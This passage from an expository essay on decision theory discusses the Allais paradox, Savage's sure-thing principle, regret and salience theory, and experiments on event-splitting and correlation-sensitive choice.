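This contradicts the previous result, no matter how little she cares about money beyond the first 100 million. Choosing Gambles 2 and 3 also leads to a contradiction. Ambiguity can't explain the pattern, because she knows all the probabilities, unlike the people who bet on Ellsberg's urns.

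### Savage's numbered tickets

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4. He described the episode in *The Foundations of Statistics*, where he kept the probabilities but changed the prizes to 500,000 and 2,500,000 dollars. He then imagined carrying out the four gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
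| 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference which gamble Savage has chosen from either pair. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where both pairs offer the same choice between 500,000 dollars outright and ten chances in eleven of winning 2,500,000. He found that he preferred the outright gift, so he kept Gamble 1 but switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still felt some attraction to his first answers, but thought that in changing his mind he had "corrected an error".

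Gambles 1 and 2 both pay 500,000 on tickets 12 to 100. If we replace that shared prize with nothing, we get Gambles 3 and 4, so under P2 anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

### The premise hidden in the table

Allais had given Savage lists of probabilities, and a list doesn't specify which tickets win. Mongin credits Ole Hagen with pointing out in 1972 that other tables fit the same lists. For example, we can move Gamble 4's winning tickets to the end of the row.

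| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, rearranged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,500,000 |

The rearranged gamble still has a 10% chance of 2,500,000. But we can no longer turn the first pair into the second by changing a shared outcome, so choosing Gamble 1 and the rearranged Gamble 4 doesn't violate P2.

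An agent can make these choices without ever violating P2. One such agent values 500,000 dollars at 1 and 2,500,000 dollars at 1.05 on each ticket, but doubles these values on tickets 91 to 100. She values a gamble by adding up its values across all the tickets. Gambles 1 and 2 differ only on the first eleven tickets, where Gamble 1 is worth 11 to her and Gamble 2 is worth 10.5. Gamble 3 is also worth 11, but the rearranged Gamble 4 is worth 10 × 1.05 × 2 = 21.

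What sets her apart from Savage is that she isn't indifferent between the two versions of Gamble 4. The original version is worth only 10.5 to her, although it has the same distribution. Savage's argument therefore needs a further premise:

1. He prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.
2. By P2, he prefers Gamble 3 to the version of Gamble 4 that wins on tickets 2 to 11.
3. That version is exactly as good as every other gamble with the same distribution.
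4. By transitivity, he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, whichever tickets win.

Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious because it depends on a conveniently chosen table. This seems too harsh, since Savage's postulates imply the third step for anyone who considers the tickets equally probable. Allais repeated Hagen's objection in 1979, but he could hardly use it to defend his own position. If absolute preference means stochastic dominance, then it and continuity together also imply that the two versions of Gamble 4 are equally good. Allais therefore had to reject the second step.

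### Certainty and complementarity

Allais gave two reasons for rejecting the sure-thing principle. The first is that certainty has value in itself, and only Gamble 1 offers it. The second is that the chances in a gamble can complement each other. In Gamble 1, an 11% chance of winning 100 million is combined with an 89% chance of the same prize, which makes the prize certain. In Gamble 3, the same 11% chance is combined with an 89% chance of winning nothing.

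We can make this precise with the rule from the previous section, which values a gamble at the average of the lower result from two independent plays. Suppose someone assigns a psychological value of 100 to 100 million francs and 200 to 500 million.

| Gamble | Average value | Average lower result of two plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 109 | 99.01 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 |

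Someone who goes by the average chooses Gambles 2 and 4, but someone who follows the rule chooses Gambles 1 and 4, as Allais' prudent person does. In either pair, taking the riskier gamble removes one chance in a hundred of winning anything and raises the prize on ten other chances from 100 million to 500 million. Under the rule, the larger prize adds 1 to the value in both pairs. The lost chance subtracts 1.99 when the probability of winning falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.21 when it falls from 11% to 10%. Because the rule depends only on the distribution, this person is indifferent between equivalent gambles and still has Allais' preferences.

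Mongin finds the argument from certainty more natural, since a person choosing between Gambles 1 and 2 can see that one of them is safe. Complementarity involves comparing Gamble 1 with Gamble 3, and nobody has to choose between those two. But complementarity applies more widely, including to an example in which nothing is certain, which Georges Morlat, one of Allais' French allies, had already given the conference.

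| Gamble | Guillotined | 1,000 francs | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 49% | 50% chance of 2,000 francs |
| B | 2% | 48% | 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs |
| C | 49% | 1% | 50% chance of 2,000 francs |
| D | 50% | none | 50% chance of 1,000,000 francs |

Morlat reported that many people he considered reasonable preferred A to B but D to C. When the risk of death is already 49%, one more percentage point seems to matter less. Yet the choice between A and B differs from the choice between C and D only in 48 shared chances, which bring 1,000 francs in A and B and the guillotine in C and D. A follower of Savage would reply that the extra chance of death kills you just as surely in D as in B. This reply is more persuasive here than in Allais' example, because B's extra risk doesn't remove a guarantee.

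### Samuelson's defence

Paul Samuelson offered the conference a general reason to ignore what two gambles share. Suppose an agent chooses between gambles *p* and *q*, but will face the one she chose only with some probability, and will otherwise face gamble *r*. If she faces *r*, her choice made no difference. Since she can never receive *r* together with *p* or *q*, *r* cannot make either of them more or less valuable, and her preference should be the same as it would be between *p* and *q* alone.

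In Allais' example, *p* is 100 million for certain and *q* is a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Suppose an agent chooses between *p* and *q* and receives the one she chose with probability 0.11. If she otherwise gets 100 million, she is choosing between Gambles 1 and 2. If she otherwise gets nothing, she is choosing between Gambles 3 and 4. (This treats a gamble over gambles as equal to the one-stage gamble with the same final chances.) Like Savage, Samuelson arranged the options so that their shared part occurs in the same event under both.

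*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* illustrates the idea with a coin toss that decides whether you go to Freedonia or Sylvania. Adding travel money to the Freedonia trip makes the whole prospect better. This is hard to deny, and Allais could accept it, because the money improves one outcome and leaves the other as it was, so absolute preference favours the improved prospect. In Allais' example, however, the change replaces a certain 100 million with a gamble that may pay nothing, and dominance doesn't settle whether that is an improvement.

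Allais answered that Samuelson had mixed up two points in time. After the chance event has ruled out *r*, the agent faces a simple choice between *p* and *q*. But she decides beforehand, when *r* is still possible, and Allais thought she should then consider how the chances combine. Reasoning from the later point leaves this out. According to Mongin, Allais was the only participant to stress that Samuelson's problem has two stages and that this changes the solution.

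The answer is coherent, but it can lead someone to make a plan that she will later want to abandon. Suppose she has Allais' preferences, would take 100 million for certain rather than *q*, and holds Gamble 4 as in the first ticket table. Before naming the winning ticket, the organisers announce that it is one of the first eleven. She would now like to exchange Gamble 4 for Gamble 3, which has become a certain 100 million. This is the only case in which her choice matters, because the two gambles pay the same on every other ticket.

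Defenders of expected utility have turned this kind of problem into an argument for the independence axiom. In 1989 Mark Machina replied that some of the principles of choice over time that they rely on are unsound. For instance, the holder of Gamble 4 could stick to her plan if she thinks that the 89% risk of winning nothing is still relevant after she has escaped it. Samuelson's defence is strongest here, because it is hard to see why that risk should still be relevant when nothing that can still happen to her depends on it.

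### Was Savage's first answer an error?

Savage admitted that preferences are subjective and in one sense can't be mistaken. To show how they can be mistaken in another sense, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to order it with a radio, which brings the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he certainly wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio, and he realises he has made an error.

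In *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) use the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning to examine how Savage changed his mind. They accept that he could reason his way to a preference for Gamble 3 without starting from the belief that rationality requires P2. He only had to think that Gamble 3 is better if one of the first eleven tickets comes up, that the choice makes no difference otherwise, and that Gamble 3 is therefore better.

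But the reasoning adds a preference without removing the old one. At that point Savage preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 and also Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and he had to lose one of these preferences. On Broome's account, reasoning can't make an attitude disappear. Savage wrote elsewhere that when he looks at conflicting preferences side by side, he finds that at least one of them is no longer a preference. That is an observation about Savage, and someone else might find that the new preference had vanished instead.

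Dietrich and colleagues also looked for a mistake in Savage's first answer and found none. Allais' lists gave him every prize and every probability, and he did not miscalculate or act against his better judgement. The ticket table presented the same gambles differently. With the lists, people tend to compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, and the difference seems small. With the tickets, they tend to compare a 1% chance of nothing with no chance at all. Similarly, the radio seems cheap next to the price of a car and expensive on its own. Savage didn't explain in either case why one comparison is the right one. On their interpretation, he trusted the ticket table because his theory starts from states and the outcomes that gambles assign to them.

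Savage could reply that the table also shows when two gambles would pay the same, but he can't easily say that this information matters. According to his own theory, someone who considers the tickets equally probable should care only about the distribution, which the lists had already given him. At most, the table draws attention to an argument he might have overlooked.

The statistician Glenn Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, thought that an expected-utility analysis only compares a decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and that the comparison may or may not be convincing. In Allais' example the comparison is perfect, because the decision is already a game of chance. So someone who objects to Savage's conclusion there has to explain what is wrong with P2 even for gamblers.

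### How common the pattern is

Allais included his two choices in the 1952 questionnaire but published figures from it only in 1979. He analysed about a hundred replies from selected correspondents and members of his Paris seminar, and 46% violated expected utility in his paradox. Mongin points out that Allais didn't select the respondents by any rigorous principle and that the two groups answered different versions of the questionnaire.

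In five later, better experiments between 1968 and 1979, 27% to 61% of participants violated expected utility, and most results were between 27% and 42%. The highest figure comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who chose their amounts to provoke violations. One choice was between 2,400 shekels for certain and a gamble that paid 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01. Here 82% took the certain sum. The other choice was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% chose the chance of 2,500. Mongin reports that 61% did both and so violated expected utility, although the two percentages would imply at least 65% if everyone answered both questions.

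People who violate expected utility in these experiments mostly choose the equivalents of Gambles 1 and 4, and very few choose those of Gambles 2 and 3. If the violations came from careless answers, we would expect the two patterns to occur at more similar rates. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson systematically varied the amounts and probabilities with 19 participants and found that violations depend on the relative size of the prizes rather than their absolute size. They also found violations when no option was certain, which suggests that the value of certainty is only part of the explanation.

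Most of these experiments used lists of probabilities. MacCrimmon's earlier 1968 study tested P2 more directly by describing investments whose returns depended on a draw from 100 numbered balls.

| Investment | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% return | 5% return | 5% return |
| Risky | 500% return | Loss | 5% return |
| Safe until ball 11 | 5% return | 5% return | Loss |
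| Risky until ball 11 | 500% return | Loss | Loss |

The participants were business people, who could see which balls gave the same return under both options. About 40% still made the paradoxical choices at first, so showing people the outcome that two gambles share doesn't ensure that they will ignore it.

### Whether people change their minds

MacCrimmon then gave his 38 participants two written answers, supposedly from other people. One defended ignoring shared outcomes and the other a preference for certainty. In interviews afterwards, participants moved towards accepting the axiom, but the interviewer may have promoted it while explaining it.

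Paul Slovic and Tversky (1974) avoided this problem by replacing the interview with another round of choices. Students who had chosen as Allais would predict read an argument for Savage's principle by a fictional Dr S, and the others read an argument for Allais' choices by a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original answers, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive. Seventeen of the 29 participants made Allais' choices, before reading the arguments according to Dietrich and colleagues, but afterwards according to Mongin.

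Slovic and Tversky reversed the order with 39 other people, who rated the arguments before choosing. This group rated the argument for the axiom higher, but their choices tended to favour Allais. MacCrimmon and Larsson asked 19 people to score general rules from 0 to 10. Ten of them always chose as expected utility requires in problems of Allais' type, but on average these ten scored a rule favouring certainty above the rules they had followed.

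Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people for their answers at each stage. They first asked 110 participants, mostly students, whether they would let a rule choose between gambles for them. One rule was the independence axiom. Another was branch independence, which resembles P2 for given probabilities. Under this rule, making the same change to a part that two gambles share leaves their ranking unchanged. The researchers also offered rules that require the opposite choices.

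| | Independence | Branch independence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the rule | 83% | 82% |
| Accepted the opposite rule | 14% | 15% |
| Accepted the rule and then violated it at least once | 75% of those who accepted it | 24% of those who accepted it |
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 34% of 96 conflicts | 55% of 22 conflicts |
| Withdrew the rule and kept their choices | 16% | 0% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 47% | 41% |

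The last three rows show that when the researchers pointed out a conflict between participants' choices and a rule they had accepted, participants were more likely to change the choices than to give up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret this as evidence that violations are often mistakes, though they warn against generalising.

Their follow-up study of 500 people online weakens this interpretation for independence. People who had accepted the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and people who had accepted the opposite rule changed theirs to fit that rule equally often. Many participants may simply have been willing to follow whichever rule they had accepted. Those with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices in 36% of conflicts with independence and withdrew the axiom in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for those with above-average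 scores. So the more reflective participants did not show Savage's tendency to side with the axiom.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, raise the other objections that the implausible opposite rules may have made the axioms look better, and that only people who had accepted an axiom could resolve a conflict with it. In their own experiment in Bonn, they dropped the opposite rules and let everyone revise everything. Among the 237 participants in the main versions, only 40% accepted branch independence at the start, and 40% violated it at least once.

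They counted a violation as intentional if the participant in the end rejected the rule and still violated it, and as a mistake if she in the end accepted the rule and obeyed it. For branch independence, 58 people fell into the first group and 6 into the second, so 91% of these violations were intentional. Among people who had accepted the rule at the start, the share was 62.5%.

This way of counting has its own bias toward finding intentional violations. A participant who rejects branch independence, violates it and then changes nothing counts as an intentional violator, even if she has stopped paying attention. She counts as mistaken only if she revises her choices. The prizes were also at most 60 euros, so no participant had to give up a guaranteed fortune. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally want to obey P2 and violate it only through carelessness.

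Herweg and colleagues add that Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse (2024, 2025) confirmed Slovic and Tversky's result with contemporary methods. Humphrey and Kruse gave people arguments against their specific choices, and many kept those choices. However, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found that people revised their choices towards expected utility on average. They first asked about one-stage and compound versions of the same gambles separately, then showed people both versions together. Whether people come to agree with Savage seems to depend partly on what the experimenter shows them.

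### What people's considered choices can establish

Savage could accept all of these results and keep P2. Dietrich and colleagues point out that he compared the sure-thing principle to a rule of logic, which people's fallacies don't refute. But he thought his own preferences could show that he was wrong about the principle if they still conflicted with it after careful reflection.

Allais gave other people's choices more authority, but his "experimental" definition of rationality requires a way to recognise rational people. He picked respondents he already considered rational, and Mongin remarks that critics have mocked this, with some reason, as the prejudice of a graduate of an elite school. Mongin suggests a better test, in which participants choose between gambles, assess some general rules, and then choose again in new problems. Participants would count as rational if their final choices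 fit the rules they had accepted. If some of those who passed preferred Gambles 1 and 4 and could defend this with a general rule about certainty, nobody could dismiss their choices as confusion.

This would be good evidence against Savage's claim that no other principle is accepted as readily as the sure-thing principle. But people can pass the test with rules that neither Savage nor Allais would accept. The woman who gives double weight to payments on heads could state her rule, apply it to new bets and defend it when challenged. An experimenter could exclude her only by judging the rule itself, and consistency between her rules and her choices gives no basis for that judgment.

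## Whether it matters how outcomes are matched or described

Savage and Allais both accepted, for different reasons, that equivalent gambles have equal value. Regret theory, which the decision theorist David Bell and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed independently in 1982, rejects this rule. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* explores the idea that expected utility only appears to fail, because money alone doesn't describe an outcome. Someone who learns that another option would have paid more may feel regret, and she may accept a lower return to avoid it. The value of a payment to her then depends on what she gave up for it, so it can matter which payments from two gambles occur in the same state.

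### Comparing gambles state by state

Suppose *f* pays *f*₁ in the first state, which has probability *p*₁, and so on. In the standard version of regret theory, as Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, set it out, the agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when

*p*₁ · ψ(*f*₁, *g*₁) + *p*₂ · ψ(*f*₂, *g*₂) + … + *p*ₙ · ψ(*f*ₙ, *g*ₙ) > 0.

Here ψ(*x*, *y*) measures how she feels about getting *x* when she could have had *y*. It rises with *x*, falls with *y*, and is skew-symmetric, meaning that ψ(*x*, *y*) = −ψ(*y*, *x*). So her pleasure at getting 100 euros when she could have had nothing is exactly as strong as her regret at getting nothing when she could have had 100. If ψ(*x*, *y*) is *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*), the formula reduces to expected utility.

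Skew-symmetry makes ψ(*x*, *x*) zero, so a state in which both gambles pay the same amount adds nothing to the sum, whatever that amount is. The agent therefore satisfies P2. She also respects statewise dominance, because if one gamble never pays less than the other and sometimes pays more, its sum has at least one positive term and no negative ones. And she is indifferent between the heads bet and the tails bet on a fair coin, since ½ · ψ(100, 0) and ½ · ψ(0, 100) cancel. The same cancellation happens for any two gambles with the same distribution and only two possible outcomes.

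With three outcomes, they may not cancel. Regret theorists usually assume regret aversion, which means that large differences weigh more than proportionally. If *x* is more than *y* and *y* is more than *z*, then

ψ(*x*, *z*) > ψ(*x*, *y*) + ψ(*y*, *z*).

As a simple example, let ψ be the square of the difference between the two payments, with a minus sign if the agent got the smaller one. Missing out on 2 euros then feels four times as bad as missing out on 1. Here are three gambles on three equally probable states.

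| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *g* | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| *h* | 3 | 1 | 2 |

All three gambles pay 1, 2 or 3 euros with probability 1/3 each. Compared with *g*, *f* pays 1 euro less in States 1 and 2, and 2 euros more in State 3. The sum is (−1 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2/3, so the agent prefers *f* to *g*. Similarly, *g* pays 2 euros more than *h* in State 2 and 1 euro less in the other states, so she prefers *g* to *h*. But *h* pays 2 euros more than *f* in State 1 and 1 euro less in the other states, so she also prefers *h* to *f*, which makes her preferences cyclic.

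Now add 10 cents to every payment of *g*, which gives (2.10, 3.10, 1.10). The improved gamble strictly stochastically dominates *f*, because *f* has the same distribution as *g* had before the improvement. But the agent still prefers *f*, since

(−1.21 − 1.21 + 3.61)/3 ≈ 0.40.

She would switch only if the addition came to about 24 cents. The improved *g* doesn't dominate *f* state by state, because it still pays much less in State 3. So she obeys Allais' absolute preference if it means statewise dominance, but violates it if it means stochastic dominance.

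### Transitivity or the reduction principle

Savage's argument for equal value turned one gamble into another by swapping outcomes between equally probable events. Two such swaps turn *f* into *g*, from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 1, 3) to (2, 3, 1). The regret-averse agent is indifferent to each swap, because ψ(1, 2) cancels ψ(2, 1) and ψ(3, 1) cancels ψ(1, 3). But she prefers *f* to *g*. Inferring indifference between *f* and *g* from her indifference to each swap requires transitivity, which she violates. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derived a form of regret theory from axioms that resemble Savage's, but without transitivity and with some of the others strengthened.

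This is why it helps to refocus the dispute between Savage and Allais on transitivity and the reduction principle (that only distributions matter), as Peter Fishburn proposed in *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty*. On his approach, regret theory becomes a third position alongside Savage's and Allais'.

| | P2 | Transitivity | Reduction principle |
|---|---|---|---|
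| Savage | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Allais | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Regret theory | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The example also suggests an argument for equal value that doesn't use P2. Suppose an agent compares two gambles only by the pairs of outcomes they yield and the probability of each pair. Comparing *f* with *g* gives the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), with equal probability. Comparing *g* with *h* gives the same pairs, and so does comparing *h* with *f*. If she prefers *f* to *g*, she must also prefer *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, which violates transitivity. If she prefers *g* to *f*, she gets the opposite cycle. So if she can rank the gambles and her ranking is transitive, she must be indifferent. The same reasoning works for any number of equally probable states, because repeating a rearrangement enough times brings back the original gamble.

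The assumption about pairs is weaker than the reduction principle, since regret theory satisfies the assumption but not the principle. It is enough to give indifference between the heads bet and the tails bet without transitivity, because the pairs are the same whichever bet we put first. But the woman who counts payments on heads double would reject the assumption, because she cares which state yields the 100 euros and the list of pairs leaves this out.

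Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, proved the much stronger result that transitive preferences must be expected utility preferences even if we replace the sum in the formula with a more general way of evaluating regret. The first step of their proof was that transitivity and continuity make an agent indifferent between gambles with the same distribution. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, showed that this step fails without the assumption that she can rank all gambles. In one of their counterexamples, an agent finds each gamble at least as good as itself but cannot compare any two different gambles. Her preferences are transitive and continuous, but she is never indifferent between two different gambles.

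In their *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal add the missing assumption and explain what they meant by continuity. In their sense, if every gamble in a sequence is at least as good as a given gamble, then so is any gamble whose distribution the sequence approaches. A sequence that only repeats the heads bet approaches the distribution of the tails bet, so the tails bet must be at least as good as the heads bet. Bikhchandani and Segal acknowledge that this assumes the conclusion directly. They mention a separate proof that uses a weaker form of continuity, which applies only when the gambles in a sequence become ever more likely to pay nearly the same as the limiting gamble in the same state.

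### What is wrong with a cycle?

The best-known objection to cycles is the money pump. Suppose the agent in the example holds *g*, and nobody knows the state yet. A trader offers her *f* for *g* plus 20 cents, and she accepts because she would pay up to about 24 cents. Then the trader offers her *h* for *f* plus 20 cents, and finally *g* for *h* plus 20 cents. She accepts both times and ends up with *g* again and 60 cents less. After five rounds she has paid 3 euros, the most any of these gambles can pay.

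A regret theorist can reply that she compared two gambles each time as though nothing else were on offer. If she sees the trades coming, she is choosing among *f*, *g* and *h* together, which the formula for pairs does not cover. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, considered how people choose from larger sets when their pairwise preferences form a cycle, and suggested a more general theory. Here the three gambles differ only in the order of their payments, so she could sensibly keep *g* and her money.

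This is a good reply if the agent knows what the trader is doing. But it protects her by basing her choices on something other than her pairwise preferences, and she still loses the 60 cents if each offer surprises her.

A regret theorist could also deny that there is a cycle. Getting 1 euro when you could have had 2 is a different experience from getting 1 euro when you could have had 3. So the agent gets something different when she chooses *f* over *g* than when she chooses *f* over *h*. But we could excuse any cycle this way. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples could say that an apple instead of a pear is a different good from an apple instead of a plum. The defence is only convincing if the comparison affects how good the outcome is for her, as regret does.

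Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) raise a more practical doubt. Under the standard formula, one cycle implies cycles almost everywhere. We could give *f*, *g* and *h* the same 99% chance of some other payment, which would cancel and leave the cycle as it was. But the assumption about large differences is most plausible for small stakes. Someone may care about the difference between 8 dollars and nothing, but hardly notice the difference between 8 and 4 or between 4 and nothing. This is harder to believe when the amounts are 8,000 dollars, 4,000 dollars and nothing. Bikhchandani and Segal suspect that people produce cycles when they don't think carefully, in which case we could learn little about insurance or investments from experiments with small sums. To allow for this, they replace the standard formula with one that isn't linear in the probabilities.

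### Preferences that depend on correlation

The economist Giacomo Lanzani found axioms for preferences of this kind. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Salience Theory* (2019), the agent doesn't rank gambles one at a time. She faces a joint distribution, which gives the probability *p*(*x*, *y*) that one gamble yields *x* while the other yields *y*, and decides whether she would rather have the first gamble's outcome or the second's. Lanzani's theorem is that three axioms hold exactly when some skew-symmetric function φ represents her preferences, so that she finds the first gamble at least as good if and only if

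Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) · φ(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0,

where the sum covers all pairs of outcomes. Two of the axioms are completeness and continuity. The third is a version of independence for joint distributions. If she weakly prefers the first gamble under one joint distribution and strictly prefers it under another, she must strictly prefer it under any mixture of the two.

*Correlation Made Simple* (Lanzani, 2023), the published version, concludes that transitivity is the only von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom we must relax to allow for such preferences. If we restore transitivity, φ(*x*, *y*) becomes *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) and the agent maximises expected utility. Within this framework, then, an agent whose choices depend on correlation must have a cycle somewhere in her preferences.

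Lanzani's independence axiom still cancels outcomes that two gambles share in the same state. It therefore can't accommodate people who make Allais' choices even when a table shows them what the gambles have in common. *Axiomatizing Correlation Preference*, a paper presented at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, weakens independence to allow these choices.

Regret theory is one way to interpret φ, and salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2012, is another. In salience theory, large differences between payoffs attract attention, so people give too much weight to the states where they occur. Lanzani points out that choices alone hardly distinguish the two theories but that their implications for welfare are very different. The agent who prefers *f* to *g* may be sparing herself the pain of getting 1 euro when she could have had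 3. Or that state may just have attracted her attention, in which case choosing *f* doesn't benefit her.

### Compound gambles, splitting and merging

People sometimes choose differently when only the description of a gamble changes. Suppose you toss a coin and, if it lands heads, get a ticket with an even chance of 100 euros. Under reduction of compound gambles, this is equivalent to a 1/4 chance of 100 euros. In Savage's theory, each state can specify the results of both stages, so the compound gamble and a one-stage gamble that pays 100 euros in the same state assign the same outcomes to states. A theory that starts from given probabilities has to assume reduction separately.

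People often don't reason this way. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky described a game with a 75% chance of ending with nothing. Players who got through would receive their choice of 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they had to choose before the game began. 78% chose the 3,000. The overall chances are 25% for 3,000 and 20% for 4,000, and when Kahneman and Tversky offered these chances directly, 65% chose the 4,000.

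But the two versions may also differ in how they match outcomes. In the two-stage game, both options pay nothing if the player fails to get through. If the one-stage gambles use separate draws, there is a 15% chance that the 4,000 gamble wins while the other pays nothing, which can't happen in the two-stage game. That possibility would give a regret-averse agent a strong reason to take the 4,000 gamble. So she could make the same choices as most of these people even if she multiplied the probabilities correctly.

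A simpler change of description is to split one event into two with the same prize, or to merge two such events into one. This changes neither the distribution nor the outcome in any state. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman showed how much it can affect people's choices. They described two boxes of marbles and asked people which one they would rather draw from.

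| | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of marbles in each box | 90% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Box A | 0 | +45 | +30 | −15 | −15 |
| Box B | 0 | +45 | +45 | −10 | −15 |

Box B is at least as good for every colour, and all 88 respondents chose it. Tversky and Kahneman then merged the marbles in each box that had the same result.

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
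|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 90%: 0 | 6%: +45 | 1%: +30 | 3%: −15 |
| Box B | 90%: 0 | 7%: +45 | 1%: −10 | 2%: −15 |

In this version, 58% of 124 respondents chose Box A. The green marble wins 30 dollars in Box A and loses 10 in Box B, which makes Box A look better unless you notice the extra red marble in Box B. Regret can't justify the choice, because regret theory also favours Box B if the draws are independent. Box B's better distribution of outcomes makes it compare better, on average, with every possible result from Box A.

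The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found similar violations with gambles that offer only gains. One gamble pays 96 dollars with probability 0.90, 14 with probability 0.05 and 12 with probability 0.05. It stochastically dominates a second gamble that pays 96 with probability 0.85, 90 with probability 0.05 and 12 with probability 0.10, but about 70% of Birnbaum's students chose the second. Birnbaum also presented the same gambles with the 0.90 split into 0.85 and 0.05, and the 0.10 split into two chances of 0.05. This lined up the outcomes so that people could see the first gamble was never worse, and only around one in ten chose the second.

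### How splitting imitated regret

Splitting matters for regret theory because, as Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden showed in 1993, early experiments changed the number of events and the matching of outcomes at the same time. *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024) describes one of their tasks, in which people choose between a 45% chance of 11 and a 55% chance of 7.

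| Matching | Bet | 45% | 10% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins never overlap | Riskier | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| | Safer | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Wins overlap | Riskier | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| | Safer | 7 | 7 | 0 |

According to the regret formula, the riskier bet's advantage is larger when the wins never overlap, and the difference is

0.45 × [ψ(11, 0) − ψ(11, 7) − ψ(7, 0)].

This is positive under regret aversion and zero under expected utility. So if people take the riskier bet when the wins never overlap and the safer bet when the wins do overlap, their choices seem to confirm regret theory.

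A natural display would merge the last two columns when the wins never overlap, since each bet then pays the same in both. The safer bet's prize of 7 would appear once in that problem but twice in the other. If people give more weight to a prize they see twice, the safer bet will look better when the wins overlap, which regret theory also predicts. We can avoid this confound by showing three columns in both problems, as in the table. When Starmer and Sugden controlled for splitting, the apparent effect of matching became much weaker and was no longer statistically significant.

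The same problem also arose in experiments on salience theory. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, tested 296 students in Beijing, who chose between gambles whose wins either overlapped as much as possible or were independent. One group saw three columns when the wins overlapped and four when they were independent, as in the earlier studies. The other group always saw five. Regret theory and salience theory both predict that more people will choose the riskier gamble when the gambles are independent.

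| Riskier gamble | Safer gamble | Change due to matching | Further change due to splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 125, otherwise 0 | 34% chance of 120, otherwise 0 | +11 points | +35 points |
| 25% chance of 95, otherwise 5 | 30% chance of 76, otherwise 5 | −1 point | +26 points |
| 30% chance of 145, otherwise 22 | 40% chance of 104, otherwise 22 | −14 points | +42 points |
| All three together | | −1 point | +34 points |

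Matching had a significant effect in two of the three problems, but in opposite directions, so its average effect was close to zero. Splitting raised the share of riskier choices in every problem.

Loewenfeld and Zheng also tried to replicate a salience experiment that used pairs of gambles with the same average and variance. They couldn't reproduce the original effect, even when they let the number of columns change. For the more symmetric pairs, switching from overlapping to opposed outcomes reduced the share choosing the gamble with the rare high prize from 56% to 42%, although salience theory predicts an increase. Splitting is therefore a good explanation of the first set of results, but it doesn't explain the original experiment's results with these pairs.

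### Experiments on equivalent gambles

Someone who strongly prefers the riskier bet will choose it however the outcomes are matched, so the tests above could miss a weak sensitivity to regret. Gambles with the same distribution avoid this problem. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025) used gambles with the structure of *f* and *g* in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (published in the *International Economic Review* in May 2026). In one problem the payments were (0, 53, 101) and (53, 101, 0). Regret aversion favours the first gamble, which is much better in one state, although the second is better in the other two. An agent who follows the reduction principle has no reason to choose either, so in a large group of such agents about half should choose each gamble.

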